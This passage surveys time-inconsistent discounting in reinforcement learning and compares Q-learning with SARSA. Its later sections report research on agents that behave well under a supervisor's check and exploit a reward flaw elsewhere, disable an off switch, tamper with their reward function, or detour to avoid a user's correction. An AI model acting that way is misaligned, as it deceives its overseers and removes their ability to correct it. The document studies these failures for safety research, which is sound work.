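Yet on the first day, the updating agent would also take $100 at once over $110 the next day. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* therefore separates two meanings of the term. It can refer to greater patience in a different problem whose rewards are all further away, or to a change of mind within one problem as time passes. Sozou's model produces only the greater patience. The paper also argues that the model predicts the opposite of a reversal. Someone who has decided to do an unpleasant task early should become more determined as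 the date approaches, because the expected hazard has fallen. But if a single risk affects both options, the comparison stays at 106.6 to 100. It would shift further towards waiting only if each payment could disappear separately, since the agent would then learn from the survival of both.

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) also describes Sozou's agent as time-consistent, and proves a more general result. Suppose an agent discounts both for delay itself and for the risk of not surviving, and updates on having survived. Its plans are consistent if and only if the discount for delay is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk. An outside observer sees only the product of the two discounts, so an experiment that questions people at only one time cannot distinguish real inconsistency from a sensible response to falling risk. Halevy knew of no experiment on diminishing impatience that had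 questioned people at more than one time.

The survival explanation is weaker for human lifespans because the risk of death rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people may be unsure how frail they are. Each year survived is evidence of robustness, and if this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, the expected risk can still fall.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation, people and animals change their minds for good reason, because rewards may arrive early. For example, a blackbird can wait at a raspberry bush, worth 10 and due to ripen on day 10, or at a blackberry bush, worth 12 and due on day 20. Crows may strip the bushes at a rate of 5% a day. As estimated at the start, each crop has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the blackberries are worth 6.95 at the start and the raspberries 6.79. If neither crop has ripened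 by day 10, the blackberries are worth 8.72 and the raspberries 10, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. This reversal is not time inconsistency, because the bird has learned that the berries did not ripen early. The same urge to switch could still mislead an animal in an experiment where rewards always arrive on schedule.

### Learning agents with date-based weights

Some learning programs must run without a known end time, as when a website serves a visitor who may leave at any moment. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues show that maximising undiscounted reward over an episode of random length H is equivalent to maximising discounted reward over an endless one, with d(h) equal to the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. Their algorithm multiplies the value of continuing at step h by d(h + 1)/d(h), the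 probability of reaching the next step, and keeps a separate table of values for each step up to a cut-off. It also works if the program must estimate the distribution of lengths from experience. The method excludes plain hyperbolic weights because they would imply an infinite average length.

Schultheis and colleagues treat the same problem in continuous time, with a hazard rate that the agent does not know. The agent's belief about the rate is a gamma distribution, which is more general and gives the survival curve S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a. If rewards are bounded, the value is finite when a is above 1, which again excludes the plain hyperbolic curve, where a = 1. Their value function depends on both the state and the time t, and it weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t). They find this function by training a neural network to satisfy the equation that links the value at each moment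 to the value an instant later.

In one test by Schultheis and colleagues, an agent could spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spent at first, when the risk of an early end seemed high, and invested later. They call this a preference reversal, but the agent had planned from the start to begin investing if it survived long enough. An exponential discounter would choose the same action whenever its bank balance and interest rate were the same.

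Moghimi and colleagues also fix the hyperbolic curve to the start of the episode, and let the agent care about risk as well as expected reward. The first self's attitude to risk applies to the total reward over the whole episode, so a later self must know the past rewards as well as the time to judge a gamble as the first self would. Moghimi and colleagues therefore add a running total of past rewards, which they call a stock, to the state.

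In a small example, the agent heads for one of six exits from a grid, each further away than the last. If it cares only about expected reward, changing from exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 makes it choose the nearest exit instead of the second. If it is strongly averse to risk, the same change makes it choose an even chance of 40 or 30 at the sixth exit over a certain 20 at the fourth. The risk-averse agent avoids the near exits under both kinds of discounting because their gambles may give no reward. Among the distant exits, hyperbolic discounting penalizes extra delay less than exponential discounting does, so the agent goes further.

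Fixing the discount curve to the start also changes how the agent treats risk. As the discount weights shrink, late gambles become small to the first self. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for smooth attitudes to risk, the agent eventually behaves as if it were indifferent to risk.

### A discount that depends on the state

Risk may depend on what the agent does as well as on the date. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked what form discounting must take if an agent's preferences are rational. The preferences are over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy, and over lotteries that yield one prospect or another. They must not depend on the time or on past events, and must satisfy seven axioms:

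- Asymmetry: the agent never prefers p to q and also q to p.
- Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer p to q, or q to r, it does not prefer p to r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same chance of r does not change which of the two it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and some are worse.
- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: it is indifferent between policies that lead to the same behaviour from the same state.
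- Dynamic consistency: it ranks plans for the time after an action in the same way before and after taking that action.
- Horizon continuity: the value of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching as n grows.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. From all of them together, Pitis derives a recursion for the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

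U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[ U(s′, Π) ]

The proof resembles that of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. Before acting, the agent ranks later policies by the left side. After acting, it ranks them by E[U(s′, Π)]. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings agree, including for lotteries over policies. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The factor is the discount Γ(s, a), and the constant is the reward R(s, a).

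The argument allows Γ to vary, and even to exceed 1 for some actions, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier economists had ruled out values above 1 because the utility of an agent that repeated such an action forever would grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences. A chess program, for example, doesn't have to put a value on playing the same opening move forever.

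For any such preferences and any constant γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that give an ordinary exponential discounter the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. But this agent may rank inferior policies wrongly. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff on a high, middle or low path and can jump down but not climb up. The paths are worth 50, 0 and 100 respectively. Under the constructed rewards with γ = 0.9, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path is worth −20, which reverses their order. This matters if the agent never finds the best policy.

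### Combining objectives with different discount rates

Conflict can return when an agent serves several objectives, each of them consistent on its own. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Work has a reward of 0.3 and γ = 0.9, while play has a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.5. Adding the two values gives:

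- always play: 1.00
- always work: 3.00
- play once, then always work: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20
- play twice, then always work: 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Each day it makes the same calculation, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four outcomes.

Pitis proves that fixed weights can't avoid this in general. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if the combined preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and are indifferent whenever every objective is, then the combined value is a weighted sum, c₁V₁ + c₂V₂. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their values tomorrow. The agent compares the plans as follows:

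- today: c₁γ₁D₁ + c₂γ₂D₂
- tomorrow: c₁D₁ + c₂D₂

The two sums have the same sign for all possible plans only if γ₁ equals γ₂. Objectives with different discount rates therefore cannot be combined consistently using a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own γ after every step, so that the weights depend on history. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The state needs only one extra number per objective, its accumulated discount factor, rather than the whole history.

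Pitis does not regard this as a complete answer, because it lets the first self decide for all later ones. If an agent serves people over a long time, those alive at the start would decide for everyone who comes later. One compromise is to reset the factors every N steps, but the agent in the example would then play every N steps. Another, which Pitis calls historical discounting, sets the new weights at each step to η times the inherited weights plus 1 − η times those of the current self, so the influence of early selves fades.

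To test it, Pitis has the agent's taste for constant play change over ten steps into a taste for playing once every ten steps.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
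| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first self loses almost nothing because it gives little weight to the distant future, and later selves eventually get what they prefer. However, the agent's preferences are no longer perfectly consistent.

### Consistency on paper

Adding the date, a running total or a set of factors to the state can turn conflicting preferences into consistent ones. In a 2020 post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong warned that this consistency may be only formal. The post is about impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it changes the world too much. Some of them measure change by what the agent could now achieve. This can give the agent a reason to restrict its own later actions. A penalty that depends only on the current and previous states is part of an ordinary reward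 function, and it seems to give the agent no such reason.

But the same restriction can be described as a change in the agent's actions or in its state. Suppose the agent wants to stop its later self from going south. We can say that it removes "go south" from the list of actions, or we can leave the list alone and say that it moves to a new state where "go south" has the same effect as some other action. Under the second description, the set of actions never changes and the agent counts as time-consistent, even though it has made sure that its later self can't go south.

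A reader of the post replied that the trick reduces the penalty only if whoever calculates it takes the restriction into account. If an outside system calculated the penalty as though the agent could still go south, the agent would gain nothing.

Armstrong's objection also applies to the gym. A designer could make "inside, with the door locked" a separate state, but the self in that state would still rather go home. The factors that Pitis adds to the state, by contrast, change what the later self prefers. On the second day, the agent in the work example wants to work, so it would give up nothing for a lock that kept it from playing.

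## Whether Q-learning is naive and SARSA sophisticated

Q-learning values the next state by its best available action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that some variants of SARSA may naturally account for how a new reward function will alter the agent's later actions, as a sophisticated agent does. Q-learning may naturally ignore this effect and so behave like a naive agent.

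Their paper makes the suggestion in one sentence. It rests on two earlier analyses of agents whose actions someone else sometimes overrides but whose preferences never change. Extending the suggestion to agents with conflicting preferences takes further work, because Q-learning and SARSA in their usual form discount by a constant γ.

### The cliff walk

The best-known comparison of the two rules comes from a textbook. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, have an agent cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move has a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a ready-made program of the problem, gives the exact layout, from which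 one can count the moves on each route:

| Route | Moves | Total reward without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge of the cliff | 13 | −13 |
| One row higher | 15 | −15 |
| Along the top row | 17 | −17 |

While learning, both agents move in a random direction 10% of the time. One of the four directions is down, so an agent next to the cliff has a 2.5% chance of falling on each move. Q-learning found the values of the route along the edge, and its agent sometimes fell. SARSA found a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The SARSA agent collected more reward per episode, although Q-learning had found the better route for an agent that never moves at random.

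On the edge route, a random move can send the agent off the cliff from any of eleven squares, the start and the ten squares above the cliff. The agent avoids falling at each square with probability 0.975, so it passes all eleven about three times in four (0.975^11 ≈ 0.76). On average it falls roughly once every three episodes, which reduces its return by about 30 per episode. The route along the top takes only four extra moves.

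When the agent arrives on an edge square, Q-learning updates the value of the move that brought it there using the estimate for going right, the best action. SARSA uses the estimate for the move the agent takes next. That move is usually also to the right, but on 2.5% of arrivals it is the step into the cliff, whose estimate is below −100. On average, this lowers SARSA's value for entering the square by about 2.5, and each further square along the edge lowers it again.

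*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) points out that walking right above the cliff is optimal only if all later actions are optimal too. In its simulations, Q-learning agents did worse in this environment the more often they moved at random. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook chapter, warns that when some rewards are large and negative, ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous.

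So the Q-learning agent makes the naive agent's mistake of planning on later actions that it will not take, but the cause is different. The cliff walker's preferences are the same on every square, and it never wants to step off the edge. In the gym example, the agent goes home because by then it prefers to.

As Sutton and Barto note, Q-learning and SARSA both arrive at the edge route if the rate of random moves gradually falls to zero, because their targets are the same when the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. The rate does not have to reach zero for the edge to be the better route. If the rate is ε, the risk of falling from the ten edge squares reduces the expected return by about 260ε, while moving up one row reduces it by 2 because it adds two moves. The edge is therefore better for any ε below about 0.8%, even for an agent that allows for its own random moves.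 An agent with conflicting preferences, however, departs from its plan without any randomness, so naive and sophisticated planning still differ for that agent no matter how little it explores.

### A problem with two states

*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) studies learning in a small problem where preferences conflict. The agent has β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, and it moves between two states forever.

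- In state 1, action a1 pays 0 and leads to state 2.
- In state 1, action a2 pays 2 and leads to either state with equal probability.
- In state 2, the only action pays 17 and leads back to state 1.

The agent thus has to choose between a small reward now and a better chance of the 17 at the next step. Let V(1) and V(2) be the ordinary exponential values of the two states, given what the later selves will do. The present self multiplies these values by βγ = 0.4, so from state 1 the two actions are worth

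a1: 0.4 V(2)

a2: 2 + 0.4 × [ V(1) + V(2) ]/2

The first exceeds the second if 0.2 [ V(2) − V(1) ] is above 2. In other words, a1 is better if being in state 2 tomorrow is worth at least 10 more than being in state 1. Whether it is depends on the later selves:

| What later selves do in state 1 | V(2) − V(1) | Value of a1 now | Value of a2 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a1 | 9.44 | 18.89 | 19.00 |
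| always a2 | 10.71 | 16.86 | 16.71 |
| each with probability 1/2 | 10.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 |

(Eshwar and colleagues print 16.83 and 16.77 in the middle row, but their rewards and probabilities give the figures shown here.)

If the later selves always take a1, they leave state 1 at once, so landing there tomorrow does little harm and the present self would rather take the 2. If they always take a2, they may stay in state 1 for several steps, so landing there does more harm and the present self would rather take a1. Each self wants to do the opposite of what it expects the others to do. The even mix is the only equilibrium among policies that depend only on the current state, so this is one of the two-state problems where a sophisticated agent has to randomise.

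The conflict occurs only in a narrow range of β. If β is above about 0.53, a1 is better whatever the later selves do, and if it is below about 0.47, a2 is. At β = 0.5 the agents part as follows, starting from state 1:

| Agent | What it does in state 1 | What it expects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | a2 on the first step, a1 from then on | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| Sophisticated | a1 or a2 with equal probability | 18.00 | 18.00 |
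| Naive | a2 every time | 19.00 | 16.71 |

The naive agent plans to take the 2 just once, and it makes the same plan on every visit. Eshwar and colleagues observe that selves who know about the conflict could reach the same outcome if each assumes that later selves will show more restraint.

### Learning from the best next action

A program that does not know the rewards and probabilities has to learn these values from experience. The first action of a precommitted plan maximises (1 − β) times the immediate reward plus β times the optimal exponential Q-value, and Q-learning can already estimate the second part. Eshwar therefore uses a learning rule with two tables of estimates. The table Z holds exponential values and the table Q holds quasi-hyperbolic ones:

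Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over b of Z(s′, b) − Z(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (1 − β) r + β Z(s, a) − Q(s, a) ]

The update for Z is plain Q-learning. The update for Q adds the extra weight that the present self gives to an immediate reward. Eshwar proves that both tables converge to the correct values with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace. In the two-state problem they converge to these values:

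| | Z | Q |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, a1 | 37.78 | 18.89 |
| State 1, a2 | 36.00 | 19.00 |
| State 2 | 47.22 | 32.11 |

The agent's behavior depends on which table it uses. If it always takes the action with the highest Z, it takes a1 every time, like an exponential discounter. If it uses Q for its first action and Z from then on, it carries out the precommitted plan and gets 19.00. Eshwar designed the rule for this purpose. If it uses Q at every step, it is a naive agent and gets 16.71.

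The naive agent errs because its two tables favor different actions in state 1. Its estimate of 19.00 for a2 comes from Z, which is calculated as if the agent will take a1, the action with the highest Z, on its next visit to state 1. But on that visit the agent chooses by Q and takes a2 again. The lower return that follows doesn't correct the estimate, because the update target uses the next action with the highest Z, regardless of which action the agent then takes.

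This confirms the Q-learning half of the parallel, but only for some agents. Q-learning's maximum gives an agent naive values, but the agent is naive only if it also uses those values to choose again at every step. An agent that keeps to its first plan can use the same tables.

Running ordinary Q-learning with βγ in place of γ would save a table but remove the present bias. The program would multiply by β again at every further step, making it an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.4. In the two-state problem it would always take a1 and never show a preference reversal. It would also discount distant rewards more heavily than the original agent does.

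### Learning from the action taken

The rule that Eshwar and colleagues proposed in 2024 has one table of estimates, W, for the quasi-hyperbolic value of the policy that the agent is following. Its derivation starts with the sums that two successive selves assign to the same future:

today: W = r + βγ r′ + βγ² r″ + …

tomorrow: W′ = r′ + βγ r″ + …

Multiplying tomorrow's sum by γ gives γr′ + βγ² r″ + …. All its terms from r″ onwards match today's. Only the first is wrong, because tomorrow's self gives full weight to a reward that today's self multiplies by β. Subtracting the excess gives

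W = r − (1 − β)γ r′ + γ W′

The learning rule uses this as its target:

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + α [ r − (1 − β)γ r′ + γ W(s′, a′) − W(s, a) ]

Here a′ is an action drawn from the agent's current policy and r′ is the reward it brings. This is SARSA with one correction term, a simple case of the correction that Lesmana and Pun apply to the Bellman recursion. They need a separate estimate for every pair of a self and a later date. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a single term is enough because two successive selves disagree about the relative weight of only one reward.

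For the policy of always taking a2, the rule reproduces the table's value in state 1. After a2 in state 1, the next reward is 2 or 17, averaging 9.5, and the next estimate is 16.71 or 29.57, averaging 23.14. The target is then 2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 23.14 = 16.71. Without the correction, the estimate would settle at 31.43, the value an exponential discounter gives this policy.

The agent must also improve its policy while it learns. Eshwar and colleagues give every action in every state a score, and the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. After each round, an action's score rises if its estimate W is above the average for that state under the current policy, and falls if it is below. The scores change in much larger steps than the estimates, so the policy adapts almost fully to the current estimates before they change much.

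At β = 0.5, this pushes the two estimates for state 1 towards each other. When a1 has the higher estimate, the policy moves to a1, and the estimates drift towards 18.89 for a1 and 19.00 for a2. Before they reach those values, a2 overtakes a1 and the policy moves to a2. The estimates then drift towards 16.86 for a1 and 16.71 for a2, which puts a1 ahead again. In the limit, the two estimates stay equal and settle at 18, the value of the even mix.

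Eshwar and colleagues prove a weaker result than the convergence theorem for the rule with two tables. The estimates W stay bounded, and if they and the policy converge, the limiting policy is an equilibrium, but convergence is not guaranteed. The usual convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on an update that brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and nobody knows of such an update for these equilibria.

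Their test uses another two-item shop with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. Here an item costs 500 and sells for 900, each unsold item costs 50 a day, and daily demand is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Over several runs, the program found three different equilibria.

| Policy | Order with no stock | Order with one item | Value with no stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refill to two | 2 | 1 | 1,228 |
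| Equilibrium A | 1 (30%) or 2 (70%) | 0 | 1,064 |
| Equilibrium B | 1 (53%) or 2 (47%) | 0 (53%) or 1 (47%) | 1,053 |
| Equilibrium C | 1 (80%) or 2 (20%) | 1 | 1,041 |
| Naive | 1 | 0 | 831 |

All the values are those of the self who places today's order. A different learning method, which adjusts the policy in whatever direction most increases its total value, found the policy of refilling to two. That policy is worth more than any equilibrium, but it isn't stable. When the shop is empty, a manager who expects to follow the policy from tomorrow can get 1,235.5 by ordering only one item today. The method doesn't detect this temptation because it evaluates the effect of changing the policy on every day it applies, whereas a tempted self considers changing only today's order. A manager who gives in every day gets the naive result.

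The naive policy is also not an equilibrium here, although it was in the earlier shop, which had different costs and demand. If all later selves order naively, today's self would get about 840 by ordering two items. A sophisticated manager partly makes up for what later selves will fail to do, while a naive one sees no need to.

SARSA's half of the parallel therefore also holds once the rule contains the correction. But a rule that takes a maximum can also predict the agent's next choice correctly. Suppose the target for W uses the next action with the highest W, instead of one drawn from the agent's policy. The prediction is correct if the agent then chooses that action. In problems with a last step, a rule of this kind reproduces backward induction, and Lesmana and Pun's learning method that resembles Q-learning works this way. The rule with two tables is naive when the agent acts on Q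 because the rule takes the maximum over Z, while the agent chooses by Q.

### When someone overrides the agent's actions

Researchers often contrast the two rules by calling SARSA on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate and improve the policy that generates their data, and off-policy methods as those that learn about one policy from data that another generates. If SARSA's foresight came from being on-policy, every on-policy rule should have it.

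Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this is not so. They study agents whose chosen action may differ from the action that takes effect, for example because a supervisor steps in or a damaged motor fails to respond. Exploration can also count as a modification. The cliff walk then fits their model, because the agent chooses to go right and a random move sometimes replaces that choice.

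Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of SARSA for settings where an agent's actions can be modified. Virtual SARSA's target uses an action a′ that the agent's policy would choose, while Empirical SARSA's uses the action that takes effect. The two are the same when nobody modifies the actions. Langlois and Everitt prove what each learner converges to, provided that it tries every action in every state infinitely often and, for the SARSA rules, that the agent's own exploration fades.

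| Learner | Next action in the target | Estimates converge to |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best available | the optimal values for a world without modifications |
| Virtual SARSA | one drawn from the agent's policy | the same values as Q-learning |
| Empirical SARSA | the one that takes effect | the true values given the modifications, if a solution exists |

Virtual SARSA is on-policy, but like Q-learning it ignores modifications. Once its exploration has faded, its policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so its target is the same as Q-learning's.

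Empirical SARSA has a solution only if some estimates are correct for the greedy policy they produce, and sometimes no such estimates exist. A similar difficulty arises in the two-state problem, where each deterministic policy makes the other action look better.

Langlois and Everitt built an environment to test the learners. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten the environment sends it to the other place. In either place, the agent can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3, respectively. When the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward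 of −3.

They also trained an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that score well, without assuming anything about how one step leads to the next. All 100 runs of each method produced the behaviour shown here. The average rewards follow from the rules of the environment.

| Learner | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
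| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

For comparison, an agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8.

Q-learning keeps choosing reality because it values being there at 3, its estimate for exploiting the flaw. The supervisor almost never lets the agent exploit it, but when the agent has to abort instead, the program records the −3 under "abort" and leaves the estimate for exploiting unchanged. Empirical SARSA records results in the same way, so once in reality it also tries to exploit the flaw. The two differ one step earlier, because empirical SARSA bases its value for choosing reality on the action that took effect there, which was to abort.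 It therefore chooses the simulation. This means it accounts for interference with its later actions, but not with the action it is currently choosing.

The evolution strategy allows for both, behaving well in the simulation, where the supervisor is looking, and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA may be preferable, even though they earn the least reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

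They also ran the four learners in two grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. They shrank the grid for the whisky test. Evenly random moves do little harm on a small grid, so they also biased the random moves away from the goal.

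| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | no | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

A designer would want a learner to leave the off switch alone in one world and avoid the whisky in the other, but no learner did both. A learner that takes later interference into account has a reason both to avoid the whisky and to disable the off switch, while one that ignores it has no reason to do either. Virtual SARSA's results for the off switch were somewhat unsteady, with its probability of disabling the switch rising late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this rise to their fixed learning rate.

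Designers can choose which kinds of interference a learner takes into account by choosing which actions the program records. If the program records the action a drunken agent intended instead of the move it made, the randomness becomes part of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Q-learning then learns that drinking makes every later action less reliable, and avoids the whisky. The same learner can still ignore the off switch if the program records the actions that take effect there. This works only if the interference depends solely on the current state and what the agent's policy would do in it. The supervisor who checks the simulation looks at the policy in a different state, so changing which actions are recorded could not make Q-learning take that supervisor into account.

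These results support the sentence in Everitt and colleagues, including its restriction to some variants of SARSA. They also show that the restriction is needed, because variants of SARSA differ in how they handle later departures from a plan. Even Q-learning's response to such departures depends on what its designer counts as an action.

### Rewards that change hands

An override changes what the agent does later but not how it values the results. When a designer replaces the reward function, the values change too. Ordinary SARSA can't keep the old values because it has only one table, which it updates from whatever rewards it receives.

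For example, an agent might have to choose between going through a door and taking a detour that gives a reward of −1. Both routes lead to a room where it can do x or y. Under the original reward function, x is worth 10 and y is worth 0. Going through the door changes the reward function so that x is worth 0 and y is worth 20. The designer restores the original function before each episode, so the agent can learn from many attempts. There is no discounting.

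A sophisticated agent with the old preferences predicts that beyond the door it will do y, which it now values at 0. It takes the detour, worth 9. A naive agent expects to do x beyond the door, for 10, so it goes through, and then does y. Whether the two learning rules reproduce these choices depends on how the program scores the rewards in the room:

| Learning rule | Scores rewards in the room by | Value of the door | Value of the detour |
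|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the function in force at the time | 20 | 9 |
| SARSA | the function in force at the time | 20 | 9 |
| Q-learning | the old function | 10 | 9 |
| SARSA | the old function | 0 | 9 |

In their usual form, Q-learning and SARSA both record the 20. An agent using either rule seeks out the door because the new function gives higher rewards. Neither a naive nor a sophisticated agent with the old preferences would seek it out for that reason. The parallel appears only in the last two rows, where the program scores later rewards by the agent's original function. It also needs a second table for the new function, because it must choose between x and y by the new scores but judge the results by the old ones. Similarly, for present bias, the correction in the rule for W converts tomorrow's values into today's, so that one table can guide both days' choices.

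Even when the old function is used for scoring, SARSA cannot predict its later choices from a description of the change, as a sophisticated planner can. It has to make those choices first and learn from the results. In the cliff-walking task, for example, it learns to avoid the edge only after falling off.

Suppose the door has had no effect until now, so the agent has always done x in the room beyond it and values the door at 10. The designer then makes the door switch the agent to the new reward function. The agent's table hasn't changed, so it still goes through the door, but now it does y. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the door falls from 10 to 9, the same as its estimate for the detour. After another trip the estimate falls to 8.1, and from then on the agent takes the detour. It learns to avoid a third change of its reward function only by going through two. If the designer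 makes the change only once and does not restore the old function, the agent never uses what it has learned, because by then it is choosing by the new function.

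## What an agent should do about coming changes to its reward function

An agent whose reward function will change only once can't learn from experience how to handle the change. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand how it should score what happens after the change and what it should assume about its own later actions.

An ordinary Q-learning or SARSA agent may seek out a change that brings it higher rewards, like the one behind the door. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's goal with a function that always returns 1. After giving that command, the agent gets the highest possible score whatever happens on the board, and only has to make sure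 that nobody restores the old function.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes one remedy, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. The program makes a change only after proving that the change will bring more utility than leaving the code alone, as measured by its current utility function. It can therefore adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that doing so is better by the old one.

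In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call the general principle current-reward-function optimisation. Let S_t be the state at step t, θ_t the reward function in force at that step, and R(S_t; θ) the reward that a function θ gives for the state. At step k, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums over all later steps t:

- Standard agent: the sum of R(S_t; θ_t)
- Current-reward-function agent: the sum of R(S_t; θ_k)

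A current-reward-function agent must be able to evaluate imagined states with its current reward function. The chess agent could then see that making the function always return 1 would not win any games, so it would no longer have a reason to run the command.

But the principle also makes the agent time-inconsistent. At the next step it evaluates everything by θ_(k+1), so its goal changes whenever the reward function does. It might spend several steps moving rocks into a goal area and then, after a change, several more moving them out to make room for diamonds.

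Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways for the agent to plan. A TI-considering agent is a sophisticated planner. It predicts that each later self will act on the reward function that self has by then, and picks the action that is best by its present function given those later choices. It plans by backward induction over every combination of state and reward function. A TI-ignoring agent is a naive planner that assumes it will keep acting on its present function, so it never has to predict a reward function.

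A hyperbolic discounter with foresight can only constrain its later self's choices or plan around them, but an agent that foresees a change to its reward function may be able to prevent it.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. At every step, its reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

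The user wants diamonds. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead, but if the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects it by setting θ_diamond to +1 and θ_rock to −1. Each parameter also has its own square, and stepping on it flips the parameter between −1 and +1.

| Agent | Scores later states by | Expects later actions to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the function in force at the time | the function in force at the time | sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
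| TI-considering | its present function | the function in force at the time | avoids the user and the parameter squares, and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | its present function | its present function | crosses the user's square and gathers diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent completes the user's task without having planned to. It starts in the top row with a wall on its right and the user directly below. The shortest way to get behind the nearest rock is five moves long and crosses the user's square, and two more moves push the rock into the goal area. Going round the user takes two moves longer. Suppose that an episode lasts 30 moves and the agent delivers only one object, either this rock or a diamond. Scoring the delivery by the original function, the agents value the two routes as follows:

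| Agent | Through the user's square | Around the user |
|---|---|---|
| TI-ignoring | 24 | 22 |
| TI-considering | below 0 | 22 |

The TI-ignoring agent takes the shorter route toward the rock. On the way, the user corrects its reward function, and the agent then pursues diamonds instead. The TI-considering agent predicts that after the correction it would deliver a diamond, which earns −1 at every step under its current reward function, so it takes the detour to avoid being corrected.

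This good result depends on the layout. If the user stood one square to the left, the TI-ignoring agent would walk straight past and gather rocks for the whole episode.

### The path from action to later action

To find out which agents have a reason to interfere with their reward function, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams with an arrow from each quantity to those it affects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward that it counts. For the later reward function, the chains are these:

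- Standard agent: action now → later reward function → later reward
- TI-considering agent: action now → later reward function → later action → later state → reward as the present self scores it
- TI-ignoring agent: no such chain, because it plans as if the later reward function had no effect on its later actions

An agent has no motive to tamper with its reward function if the chain is missing, and it may have none even if the chain exists. For example, a standard agent gains nothing by tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

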